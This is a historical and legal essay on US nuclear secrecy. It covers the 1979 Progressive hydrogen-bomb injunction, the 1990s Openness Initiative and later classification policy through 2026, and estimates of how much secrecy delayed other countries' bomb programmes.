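In February 1979 Day sent a draft to the Argonne physicists. They found serious errors. The draft gave no sizes or proportions, and they couldn't tell how closely the drawings matched a real warhead. Most of them thought it was harmless, but George Stanford worried that it would take away some of the hydrogen bomb's mystique and prompt somebody to start work on one. Day answered that he wanted to destroy the mystique because he thought its real effect was to keep the American public ignorant. Another copy reached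 George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to print it. When that failed, he gave his copy to the Department of Energy.

On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the department and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. They could hardly answer without revealing something. On 1 and 2 March they told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, Knoll said he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's background could so easily have found perhaps the country's most important secret. The magazine's lawyer then told the department that the magazine would publish the article unless the government promptly got a restraining order.

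The government sued on 8 March. The first judge disqualified himself, and the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March. By Morland's account, Warren had not read the article. He said he would want to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda. The next day Energy Secretary James Schlesinger telephoned editors at several large newspapers, partly to stop them from printing the article themselves. When one asked whether the precedent or "the thing itself" concerned him, he said that both did and that either "would be sufficient."

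At the hearing on 26 March, Warren said he was ready to issue a preliminary injunction, which would last until the case was decided, but first he offered the two sides mediation. A panel of two weapons scientists and two media representatives, chaired by a lawyer or retired judge, would have ten days to decide which passages to delete. The Federation of American Scientists, which feared that the case would damage both press freedom and efforts against the spread of weapons, had urged him to give the parties a last chance to settle. The editors refused mediation because they considered their First Amendment rights non-negotiable, according to Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a New Zealand newspaper report. Warren issued the injunction that day.

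### What the government had to prove

To get an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, the government had to show that the article contained Restricted Data and that the editors had "reason to believe" it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The editors argued that they had no such reason, because anyone who looked hard enough could find all of the article's information elsewhere, and other countries already had it or could get it.

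Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, found that the defendants had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, mainly because he concluded that some of it was not public, or at least not public in the same form. But a writer who has worked something out from encyclopedias has some grounds for thinking that foreign governments can do so too. The officials' warnings of 1 and 2 March made the finding easier to defend. If a warning is enough, though, officials can give an editor the required reason to believe by telephoning.

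The editors' other defence was the First Amendment. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said that a government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, but left very little room for other restraints. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

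Warren thought the Pentagon Papers were different because they were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute covered them. He also held that Morland's article met Stewart's test, but his findings don't quite support this. In one, he wrote that publication "could materially reduce" the time certain countries would need to get a hydrogen bomb, and in another that it "will result" in immediate damage by speeding them up. That May, *The Progressive* printed excerpts from the affidavits as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. In one, a government witness noted that the existing hydrogen bomb powers had taken two to nine years after their first fission test to develop one. It is hard to call damage immediate when it takes years to arrive, even if it might be enormous and irreparable.

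Warren compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime. The comparison overlooks Ridenour's distinction between military plans and facts about nature. If foreign physicists had already worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, stopping a magazine from explaining it would achieve much less than keeping a troopship's sailing date secret.

### Whether public facts can add up to a secret

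The government conceded that some of Morland's information was public, but argued that combining public facts can create a secret if the result is dangerous enough. Warren agreed that combining them takes skill, because the writer has to ask the right questions and recognize which facts matter. He gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. But the example also helps the defence, because it shows that an outsider can discover a secret without a leak.

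An article based on published sources can still help a bomb designer by showing which hints are correct. Suppose a design depends on ten yes-or-no choices, and published sources contain hints in both directions on each. That leaves 1,024 possible designs, so an article that identifies the right one saves a great deal of work. But if a physicist can eliminate all but four with a few calculations, it saves very little. The two sides disagreed about which situation was closer to the truth. Government witnesses said the literature mixed correct hints with wrong ones and that sorting them out would take "extensive analysis and creativity". A defence witness said competent people would reach Morland's ideas "not within years, but within hours".

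Neither group was in a good position to judge. One defence affidavit pointed out that people who already know a secret have trouble telling what others could deduce without it, and the same problem affected outsiders who had read Morland's draft. The Argonne physicists admitted that a couple of his ideas had not occurred to them, though none of them had ever tried to work out the design. After reading the draft, they were confident that any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably think of these ideas.

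Bethe, whose affidavit impressed Warren, argued the point privately with Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapons designer who testified for the magazine. Their letters appear in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002). In April 1979 Kidder sent Bethe a set of published articles on fusion, including Teller's encyclopedia entry, that he thought together revealed the secret. Bethe reviewed each one and found that none revealed much. He doubted that anybody dangerous would put them together, since the most creative scientists "do not usually read very much".

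Kidder replied that a government serious about hydrogen bombs would set up a competent group to search the literature systematically. He saw no chance that such a group would miss these articles or fail to work out the secret from them. He argued that if the secret was as vital as three cabinet secretaries had sworn, nobody could also assume that a rival would search for it amateurishly.

Bethe had two good replies. He wrote that France had competent scientists and very much wanted a hydrogen bomb, yet took ten years after its first atomic test to build one. (It took eight and a half, because that test was in 1960, not 1958 as he had it.) Kidder thought the delay could have had other causes. Bethe also pointed out that Morland had visited sensitive American plants, which would not have admitted a citizen of South Africa or Argentina, the two countries that worried Bethe most. So Morland's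 success did not prove that scientists in those countries could find the secret.

The exchange ended with a handwritten note in which Bethe still disagreed about France but told Kidder that on two of the exhibits "you are right". One was a magazine article that referred readers to a Soviet paper containing an idea that American officials still classified. The other was Teller's encyclopedia entry, whose drawings revealed something that the classification guide listed as secret. Bethe thus conceded that part of what the government was defending in court was already in an encyclopedia, but he didn't withdraw his view that Morland's article went further than anything in print. Kidder therefore overstates the note when he takes it as an admission that the secret had been public for years.

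Kidder's argument is more convincing for a determined government with good physicists, and few others could have used the information. Bethe's is stronger for a country that had not decided whether to build nuclear weapons. He feared that an easy route to the hydrogen bomb might tempt such a country to start. Kidder thought such a government would give far more weight to the political risks of the necessary tests than to anything in Morland's article.

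### Warren's unequal errors

Warren admitted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He ruled for the government largely because of what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

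This can be written as a rule. Stop the article if

p × C > (1 − p) × S

Here p is the chance that publication leads to a catastrophe that an injunction would have prevented, C is the harm from the catastrophe, and S is the harm from stopping harmless speech. If C is a billion times S, the judge should stop the article whenever p is above about one in a billion. If annihilation counts as infinitely bad, any p above zero justifies an injunction.

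No editor could win under such a rule, because nobody can prove that the chance is exactly zero. The rule would also apply to the Smyth Report, a textbook on nuclear physics or a newspaper story about a missing warhead. It can also favour publication. Knoll argued that open debate made the country safer than secrecy did. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that censorship keeps voters from stopping an arms race that ends in war, the same reasoning requires the judge to let the article appear. Since annihilation is possible either way, the judge has to ask which decision makes it more likely, and he can't settle that by considering the size of the catastrophe.

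Warren found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, and that it could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. But he never estimated how likely this was or how much time such a country would save. The American Civil Liberties Union had suggested a panel of independent experts who might have helped him do so, but he decided that it would only add more opinions.

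His better argument was that a magazine can print a wrongly suppressed article later, but nobody can take back a published design. This is a good reason for a short delay while a judge hears the evidence, and at first much of the press accepted one. The *New York Times* wrote on 11 March that a week or two seemed a tolerable wait for a monthly magazine, but two weeks later it opposed the government. The argument for a delay gets weaker as the delay goes on, particularly if the information is leaking out in the meantime.

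### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

Before the lawsuit, a foreign reader could not have known whether to believe Morland. Even the Argonne physicists couldn't tell how accurate he was. But to get an injunction, the government had to persuade a judge that he was right, and it did so partly in public affidavits. Bethe stated in his that the article, "despite a number of technical errors", correctly described the essential design and operation of the weapons. Another witness, Jack Rosengren, wrote that the article went far beyond any other publication in identifying the kind of design in the American stockpile.

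DeVolpi and colleagues argue that without this confirmation the article would have been of essentially no value to another country. That probably goes too far, since a plausible idea is worth testing even without confirmation. But a foreign weapons programme could tell from the affidavits that Morland's idea would be worth pursuing once it had the article or had worked out the idea for itself. The publicity also made it widely known that a man with hardly any scientific training had found the idea, and Kidder thought this alone was ample encouragement for other countries to look for it.

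Bethe conceded the point about publicity but asked what else the government should have done. He didn't think it could let people publish major military secrets just because trying to stop them would draw attention. Kidder answered that the government should act when a secret was both major and still secret. But if it lost this case, he said, it would clearly have done better to allow publication without comment. The reviewers of the Pennsylvania physicists' manuscript had faced the same difficulty in 1946. In 1979 the government could have kept more of its evidence in the court's secret file, but the injunction would still have shown that officials took the article seriously.

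The Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, complaining that the affidavits themselves breached security. Glenn's committee sent the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified it.

### The appeal and the government's withdrawal

Meanwhile the defence was finding more of the secret in public sources. Its most damaging discovery was a 1956 progress report on nuclear weapons, which officials had declassified by mistake and anybody could read on open library shelves. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused after hearing the arguments in closed court on 12 June, according to his order of 15 June, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). His opinion was secret, and Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc* that the defendants were not allowed to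 read it.

The government had argued in March that an earlier release did not settle the matter, and that the court should compare the release's practical effect with the new article's. This argument has some merit, because a clerk's mistake in an obscure report does less damage than a magazine cover story. But the report was no longer Restricted Data, and officials had long held that they could not reclassify it. It was also hard to argue that the article would cause irreparable damage if a foreign visitor could already have read the report in a library.

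The appeals court and the Supreme Court both refused to speed up the appeal, so it was not heard until mid-September. By then government lawyers were relying on a new argument, that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. Warren had come close to this when he wrote that he saw no plausible reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear weapons. Even DeVolpi and colleagues had felt that Morland could have attacked secrecy with far fewer details. But some public questions depend on technical facts. In the late 1970s American energy policy rested partly on the claim that nobody could make plutonium useless for weapons while keeping it usable as reactor fuel, and the evidence for the claim was secret. DeVolpi disputed it, the physicist Amory Lovins defended it, and both needed technical facts about weapons to make their case. A court that denied protection to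 technical information would also have to decide where it ended and politics began.

While the case was in court, the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed the letter to Glenn in defiance of a government order. Then Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, wrote to Senator Charles Percy. Hansen had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the government classified. In his letter, Hansen included his own design, which he had worked out without seeing Morland's, and asked why the government had not prosecuted prominent insiders who he thought had revealed secrets.

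The department classified this letter too and got a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*. On 16 September another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter. The *Chicago Tribune*, which was not generally considered left-wing, had told the government that it planned to do the same. Officials could not realistically get an order against every newspaper in the country, and they dropped the case, saying that Hansen's letter had made the secret public.

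A defence witness had predicted in March that if Morland's article did not appear, another reporter would soon uncover the same information. Hansen's letter seems to support that prediction, but the evidence is imperfect because he wrote it after months of publicity and official confirmation. Some officials suspected that government scientists had helped him. Two of the Argonne physicists, whose clearances let them compare his letter with the secret court papers, could not find the similarities the officials alleged. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

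The decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, dated 1 October 1979, consists of one word, "dismissed". *The Progressive* published the article unaltered in its November issue.

### What the case left open

The dismissal freed the magazine to publish, but no higher court decided whether Warren was right. His opinion is still in the law reports, and Parker considers it a continuing precedent for decisions about classified information, although other courts do not have to follow it. No court has since decided whether the Atomic Energy Act can make secret the conclusions a private person draws from public sources, or whether technical information has weaker First Amendment protection.

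DeVolpi and colleagues think Hansen's letter let the government withdraw without damaging its born-secret reading of the Act. Wellerstein likewise says the government backed down when it looked as though it might lose. Both sides had wanted a precedent, and the magazine's supporters also had some reason to be disappointed. The government had restrained the magazine for six months without having to win a full trial, and the columnist Anthony Lewis wrote that this would remain a "dangerous precedent" for other administrations.

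Nobody has publicly traced any harm to the article. Morland points out that the five countries with acknowledged hydrogen bombs in 1979 were still the only ones more than two decades later. Wellerstein agrees that no country joined them during the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. India claimed a hydrogen bomb test in 1998 and North Korea claimed one in 2017, but by then drawings of the design were in most books on nuclear weapons.

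This record is evidence against the affidavits' claim that the danger was grave and immediate, but it is weaker evidence that the article was harmless. Few countries had fission bombs to start from, and those that did had political reasons not to test anything larger, so there might have been no new hydrogen bomb powers regardless of what *The Progressive* printed. A country that saved a year on a secret programme by using Morland's article would also be unlikely to announce it.

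The physicist Freeman Dyson at first told Morland that millions of people would suffer because of the article. But in a 1984 book he wrote that removing the design's mystery had also removed its scientific glory, and that this was probably why the number of nuclear powers had stopped growing. That effect is hard to show, as are the benefits Morland had hoped for. When Morland explained the secret at a press conference, the reporters were bored. Many of his allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought that publishing it had been rash. A former staff member of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later argued that the article had increased neither public scrutiny of nuclear weapons nor pressure for arms control inside the government.

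## The Openness Initiative and nuclear classification since, 1989 to 2026

Ten years after the *Progressive* case, the Cold War began to end. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Many secrets lost their value as a result, including old tests that the Energy Department had hidden from the Soviet Union and was still keeping secret in 1993. But weapon designs were as useful as ever to a government trying to build its first bomb.

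### O'Leary's releases

On 7 December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Secretary of Energy, announced the Openness Initiative. Its goal, according to a news release that the National Academies quote, was "to lift the veil of Cold War secrecy". She disclosed 204 previously unannounced underground nuclear tests. In her remarks, published as O'Leary (1993), *Openness*, she said these made up 20 per cent of all American tests and that the department had kept them secret to prevent the Russians from monitoring them.

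The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993) reports that the secret tests took place between 1963 and 1990 and that 36 tests accidentally released radioactive particles into the air. O'Leary also revealed that the government was storing 33.5 metric tons of plutonium in six states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reveals 204 Nuclear Tests, Plutonium Exposure* (1993), she called the disclosures the most sweeping declassification in the department's history. They also covered experiments that had exposed people to radioactive material.

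A second release followed on 27 June 1994. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Hears Calls for Openness Loud and Clear* counts 119 new declassification decisions in it, explained in hundreds of pages of fact sheets. They covered the size of the weapons stockpile up to 1961 and the amounts and locations of highly enriched uranium, of which the country had more than outsiders expected. *New details on nuclear weapons program bared*, in *Chemical and Engineering News*, adds that O'Leary gave details of a test of a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium. The test bore directly on the 1970s dispute about plutonium in reactor fuel.

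The department's list, *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions*, explains that declassifying a fact or concept allows reviewers to release any number of documents in whole or in part. Reviewers must still read the documents first, and Quist reports that the department had two large document reviews under way in 1994 and twenty by February 1997. He adds that it put a catalogue of the released documents, OpenNet, on the internet.

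In a review for the Federation of American Scientists, Steven Aftergood, a campaigner against secrecy who was peripherally involved in these events, calls the initiative the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report. He notes that environmentalists wanted to know about pollution, arms controllers wanted stockpile figures, and laser fusion scientists wanted their own field opened, which O'Leary largely did. There was also plenty of technical data that nobody asked for.

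Aftergood remembers her releasing a complete list of tests and their yields, or explosive power. But the yields cannot all have been released at first, because in 1995 a National Academies committee still listed the yields of tests since 1962 among the subjects on which disclosure was limited. The committee thought these figures were extremely unlikely to teach a would-be nuclear power anything about weapon design.

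### Advice to guard less and guard it better

O'Leary had asked for that committee's advice in February 1994. It reported to her in August 1995 through the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm. As Quist summarizes it, the department should keep "stringent security around sharply defined and narrowly circumscribed areas" and reduce or end classification elsewhere. People who wanted to keep something secret should have to justify it. The committee's test was to classify information only if

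D > B + C

where D is the damage to national security from disclosure, B is the public benefit of disclosure and C is the cost of trying to prevent it. Suppose publishing a fact would do 5 units of damage and 3 of good, and keeping it secret would cost 4. Under the 1946 Act, any damage at all was a reason to withhold it. Under the committee's test the department should publish, because 5 is less than 7.

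Nobody can measure these quantities in common units, and a small chance of an enormous D raises the same difficulty that Judge Warren had with *The Progressive*. The committee answered that the damage must "demonstrably" outweigh the rest, so that an official could not justify secrecy merely by imagining a catastrophe. This reverses the rule for Restricted Data, which is secret until somebody shows that it can be released safely.

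The department meanwhile examined its own policy. About 50 people in seven working groups reviewed the subjects covered by some 50 headquarters classification guides and 800 local ones. Each group met for only four to six days and mostly revised drafts that the declassification office had written. Their report, dated January 1997, says that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" a country's first nuclear weapon, though it can make more advanced ones much slower and more expensive to develop. It proposes keeping some technology secret even after the United States considers it obsolete, because terrorists or new nuclear states might still find it useful.

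The review group wanted Congress to abolish the born-secret rule, let the Secretary of Energy designate what counted as Restricted Data, and treat Formerly Restricted Data as ordinary defence secrets. It also wanted more secrecy in some areas, with tighter protection for 137 especially sensitive topics and a power for officials to reclassify information they had already released. Congress kept both the born-secret definition and the Formerly Restricted Data category.

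Quist, who spent his career in classification, counts only four of the group's 21 principles as real statements of policy. He also says that information on some topics was released without enough study, when the group had recommended only that they be studied further. The department's outside advisers on the Openness Advisory Panel were more positive. Their interim report of August 1997, *Responsible Openness*, commended the department for "very significant strides".

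Congress set up the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, to examine secrecy across the whole government. In its March 1997 report, the commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose rules the public cannot see. It recommended putting the ordinary classification system, which rests on presidential orders, into a statute. Officials would have to weigh the public benefit of disclosure, and most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency renewed them. Congress did not pass such a law.

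The Moynihan commission proposed governing secrecy by statute, but nuclear information already had a statute, and it was the most sweeping secrecy rule in the government. The proposal's effect would therefore have depended on what Congress wrote into the law. In 1946 Congress had started with a bill that freed basic science and ended up passing a law that covered "all data".

The department could change some rules without Congress. Its *Openness Policy* page lists 10 CFR Part 1045, the regulation of January 1998 that also covers private work. According to Quist, the regulation names 14 areas of information that officials must presume to be unclassified. It also forbids them to classify information to hide mistakes or lawbreaking, a prohibition that executive orders already imposed on other secrets. A revised version, now in force, leaves the born-secret definition alone because only Congress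 can change it, but an official who wants secrecy in the 14 areas must justify it.

### The case that the releases were reckless

O'Leary had chosen the anniversary of Pearl Harbor for her first press conference. A *Washington Times* columnist, whom Aftergood quotes, called it "the most devastating single attack" on the foundations of American security since Pearl Harbor. That description is hard to reconcile with the contents of the release, because the dates of old tests and the tonnage of stored plutonium don't show anyone how to design a weapon.

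A better argument against the initiative concerned the enormous number of papers that officials were about to read. The department had tried a mass review before, from 1971 to 1978, after the Pentagon Papers affair. According to Quist, reviewers went through about 2.8 million documents and declassified 1.46 million, reviewing each document once instead of the usual twice. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people got through 388,092 documents in 33 days. If they worked every day, each person handled about 470 documents a day, or roughly one a minute.

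In May 1978 a man without a clearance found a report with significant weapon design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. A year later he found another while searching on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union for the *Progressive* case. Congress's auditors concluded that reviewers had wrongly released 6% of the documents they declassified at Los Alamos in 1973. The department estimated the error rate for the whole declassification programme at 1% to 3%, or roughly 15,000 to 44,000 documents. It treated everything from the programme as secret again until someone could review it a second time.

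In December 1993 the department relaxed the rule for those same documents. It now required only one new review, on the grounds that each document had already been reviewed in the 1970s, even though those earlier reviews were the faulty ones. The department required two reviews for everything else, and Quist reports that few problems with the large reviews of the 1990s had come to light by the time he wrote.

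So the critics had a fair complaint about procedure. It doesn't count against O'Leary's decisions to release particular facts, such as the 204 tests, which officials had considered one by one. The Research Council could also reply that mistakes result partly from too much secrecy. A reviewer who has to recognize thousands of sensitive topics, many of them trivial, will miss more of the serious ones than a reviewer with a short list.

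### Page by page

The law that slowed declassification grew out of a different programme, which Clinton established in 1995 with Executive Order 12958. Under the order, most secret records of historical value would become public automatically after 25 years. Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data were exempt, but they were scattered through the files of agencies that had little to do with nuclear weapons. A State Department memorandum might mention where the Army kept its warheads in Europe without marking the location as a nuclear secret. Agencies were releasing whole boxes of records at a time, including some that contained this exempt information.

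In October 1998 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Jon Kyl as part of Public Law 105-261. It required agencies to check records page by page for nuclear information instead of releasing them in bulk, unless the records were highly unlikely to contain any.

In March 1999 newspapers reported that China had obtained secret information on the W-88, an advanced American warhead, and the Energy Department dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. That May a House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information on every type of warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. Prosecutors brought 59 charges against Lee for mishandling classified files, but never charged him with passing anything to China. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him for the nine months he had spent in jail awaiting trial.

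The scandal had little to do with declassification, since the suspected loss of the W-88 information dated from the 1980s, before O'Leary had released anything. In their damage assessment of April 1999, American intelligence agencies did list declassified weapons information among China's sources, alongside espionage, scientific contacts, press leaks and China's own work, but they said they could not tell how much each had contributed. That gave the critics some support, but it did not establish which declassified papers had helped.

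Congress reacted in October 1999 with Public Law 106-65, which created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent Energy Department agency that runs the weapons laboratories. The law also extended the page-by-page rule to records that agencies had already opened under Clinton's order, so reviewers went back to the National Archives and started withdrawing papers.

According to figures published by the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, reviewers had surveyed more than 200 million pages by 2006 and withdrawn 6,640, at a cost of about $22 million. That is about one page in 30,000, at roughly $3,300 per withdrawn page. Most of the withdrawn pages contained Formerly Restricted Data, such as past numbers and locations of weapons, rather than weapon designs.

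The $22 million was cheap if even one of the other pages would have saved a weapons programme several months. But the pages had been open to any visitor, and withdrawing them could not recover copies already made. The review also occupied people who could have been opening other records. In the same year the Archive showed that officials were deleting the numbers of American missiles from Cold War documents, although defence secretaries had given those numbers to Congress in public in the 1960s and 1970s. The reviewers seem to have made these deletions less to protect dangerous knowledge than because they feared the penalty for releasing too much and faced none for releasing too little.

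The Department of Energy's list of past declassifications had a similar history. The January 2002 edition, *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present*, is stamped "Official Use Only", so readers could not freely consult it. By 2012 the department was offering that edition on its website.

### The size of the stockpile

The number of American nuclear weapons is Formerly Restricted Data, so the Energy and Defense Departments have to agree before anyone can publish it. After O'Leary released figures for the years up to 1961, they published nothing comparable for sixteen years.

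| Released | President | Warheads in the stockpile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1994 | Clinton | Totals up to 1961 |
| May 2010 | Obama | Totals for 1962 to 2009, from a peak of 31,255 in 1967 to 5,113 |
| 2018 | Trump | 3,822 in 2017 |
| October 2021 | Biden | 3,750 in 2020, and the totals for 2018 and 2019 |
| July 2024 | Biden | 3,748 in 2023, and the totals for 2021 and 2022 |

The Obama administration updated its figure for the size of the US nuclear stockpile several times. The first Trump administration published one more figure, then refused to release the next in 2019. The Biden administration resumed publication in 2021, stopped, and resumed again in 2024.

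Aftergood concludes from O'Leary's years that who runs the department matters more than what its policy documents promise. In his view, her successors resembled her predecessors more than they resembled her. Some openness did continue, and the department's *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (1997) announced more data on tests and plutonium eleven months after she left. Decisions about publishing the stockpile figures partly support his view, since they changed without any change in the law. But the Trump and Biden administrations each published the figures at some times and withheld them at others.

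Officials who favour publication argue that it strengthens the American position when asking other countries to be open about their arsenals. Opponents can say that Russia and China publish no such figure, and that a government planning to enlarge its stockpile would rather not announce it in advance. The withheld totals turned out to have changed little, staying within about 1% of the 2020 figure over the next three years. Foreign planners couldn't have been sure of that, however, and an official who wants to keep rivals guessing would see their uncertainty as a reason to withhold the number even in a year when it barely changes.

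### Restricted Data on shared computers

Groves split up blueprints so that few people saw how a plant fitted together. The weapons laboratories and factories now want more of their people to work from the same digital designs. On 30 June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, for information classified as Secret and Restricted Data. It is the first cloud authorized to process such data across the whole weapons enterprise, and will connect its laboratories, plants and other sites. It will also run the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research. Defense Daily's *NNSA Explores Pilot Project With AWS For Genesis, Fed Spending Site Says* describes an Amazon contract for a "Genesis Demonstrator", worth up to $30.7 million, which may or may not pay for the same system.

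The NNSA says the cloud keeps boundaries between users. Even so, it involves the same trade-off as Oppenheimer's colloquia at Los Alamos in 1943, because a spy or a careless administrator with wide access could expose more at once.

Classified information can be mishandled without any spy being involved, as a case in Santa Barbara, California, shows. In March 2024 the contractor that runs the Special Technologies Laboratory, which develops sensors and tests for the weapons programme, discovered that classified information had been on computers not approved for it. The Department of Energy (2025) opened a formal investigation eighteen months later, in September 2025. On 16 October 2026 the NNSA issued a preliminary notice of violation proposing a penalty of $196,350, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (2026). Judging by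 the dates and the contractor, the penalty appears to concern the same incident. One of the four violations received the highest severity rating, which is for violations that harmed national security or had a high potential to do so. Officials have not identified the information or said whether anyone without authorization saw it, and the contractor can contest the findings.

The sum is modest by past standards. After police found classified files from Los Alamos on a portable drive in a worker's home, the department proposed fines of $3.3 million, then a record, as C&EN's *Record Fine For Security Breaches* (2007) reports. In July 2026 the department's investigators also notified the contractor at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, that they would investigate a poorly protected classified desktop computer, according to the *Notice of Intent to Investigate,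 PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC* (2026).

Some of these lapses go unnoticed for years. *Sandia Fined Over $577K For Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) describes how an employee of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, used classified information, some of it on weapon design, in 13 slides of a presentation. The violations began in 1997 and nobody discovered them until 2012, a period when other reviewers were searching the National Archives page by page for old warhead numbers.

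## How long secrecy delayed enrichment and weapons know-how

Officials who kept nuclear information secret hoped to delay other countries' bombs. The delay is the time between when a country would have gained a capability if the information had been open and when it actually did. Historians usually know the actual date but have to estimate the other.

Secrecy is only one of the things that slow a bomb programme. A country also needs money, uranium, capable industry and a government that wants the bomb, and it may have to get round export controls on sensitive equipment. France tested its first bomb 15 years after the United States, but its government didn't commit to building one until 1954, so secrecy can't explain most of that gap.

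Secrecy about one task also matters less if another task takes longer anyway. Suppose a country needs m years to produce the material for a bomb and d years to design one, and works on both at once. If secrecy adds s years to the design work, then

delay = max(m, d + s) − max(m, d)

If producing the material takes five years and designing the weapon takes two, and the work is done in parallel, secrecy can add three years to the design work without delaying the bomb. If it adds four, the bomb is a year late. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing the material the most difficult step in building a weapon. Secrecy about design may therefore make a rival do much more work without delaying its bomb by much.

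### What the national programmes can show

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) reprints MacKenzie's article with Graham Spinardi on tacit knowledge. The article gives approximate dates for the successful programmes and discusses Iraq's, which failed.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Information it had | What the case can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier bomb to learn from | How fast a very rich programme could go |
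| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen documents and the Smyth Report | How much time spying saved |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Wartime work at Los Alamos, then a cut-off | What people who know the design still have to redo |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Wartime work on materials, open literature | How long an industrial country took with no known design to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet help with plants, little with design | How long a much poorer country took |
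| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Open literature and a civil nuclear programme | That access to literature does not guarantee speed |
| Iraq | Mid-1970s | None by 1991 | – | Open literature and foreign purchases | What money and documents can't replace |

The Soviet case provides the closest thing to a direct estimate. The historian David Holloway writes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. Its first test was in August 1949, so by his estimate, spying saved two to three years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay posted on the EA Forum, quotes the estimate and calls it a subjective guess, but believable because checking a design is normally easier than inventing it.

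Michael Gordin, another historian, thinks it is an open question whether the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously. Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb design work, partly supports this view. He said his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. He asked for 70 people but ended up needing many times that number.

Gordin grants that the documents removed a great deal of uncertainty. The project's leaders had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. Two spies had given them the same design, so it was unlikely to be American disinformation. Without it, they would probably have pursued more than one design and might have been unlucky.

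A shortage of uranium also held the Soviet Union back. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality ore. If the supply of material set the date of the first test, a stolen bomb design would have done little to bring that date forward. But the spies' roughly 10,000 pages of technical papers also included a good deal about producing the material, so they may have shortened the longest task as well. Two years is a reasonable middle estimate of the time saved, though zero is possible.

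Holloway's figure is the delay that secrecy would have caused if the secrets had been kept. The delay it actually caused is how much earlier than 1949 the Soviet Union would have built a bomb if all the information had been open. That delay was probably small. More engineers could have read the material, but they would still have had to build the mines, reactors and chemical plants.

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the Atomic Energy Act cut off American help, they wrote a manual from memory. They hoped it would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but it spared them only some of it. In 1944 British planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

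Secrecy caused part of this delay. The team had to repeat experiments because the detailed numbers were still at Los Alamos, though the Americans could have quickly handed them over. But other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on producing the material. The team knew what the finished bomb should look like but often didn't know how to make its parts.

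Comparing these programmes with the American one gives a rough upper limit on the delay. The United States took three years with almost unlimited money, while Britain and France took five with far less. If they could not have beaten the American time even with open information, secrecy delayed each of them by at most two years once they had started. That assumption could be wrong, because the Americans spent time on methods that a well-informed successor could skip. Still, Britain and France took about the five years that Seitz and Bethe had predicted in 1946 for an industrial nation without stolen secrets.

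China's nine years are harder to interpret. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese engineers and handed over plans for an enrichment plant, but broke a promise to supply a prototype bomb. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The designers shredded their papers when they left in 1960, but the Chinese could still read some of them. Soviet secrecy, poverty and the political break between the two countries all slowed the work, and the dates alone don't show how much delay each caused.

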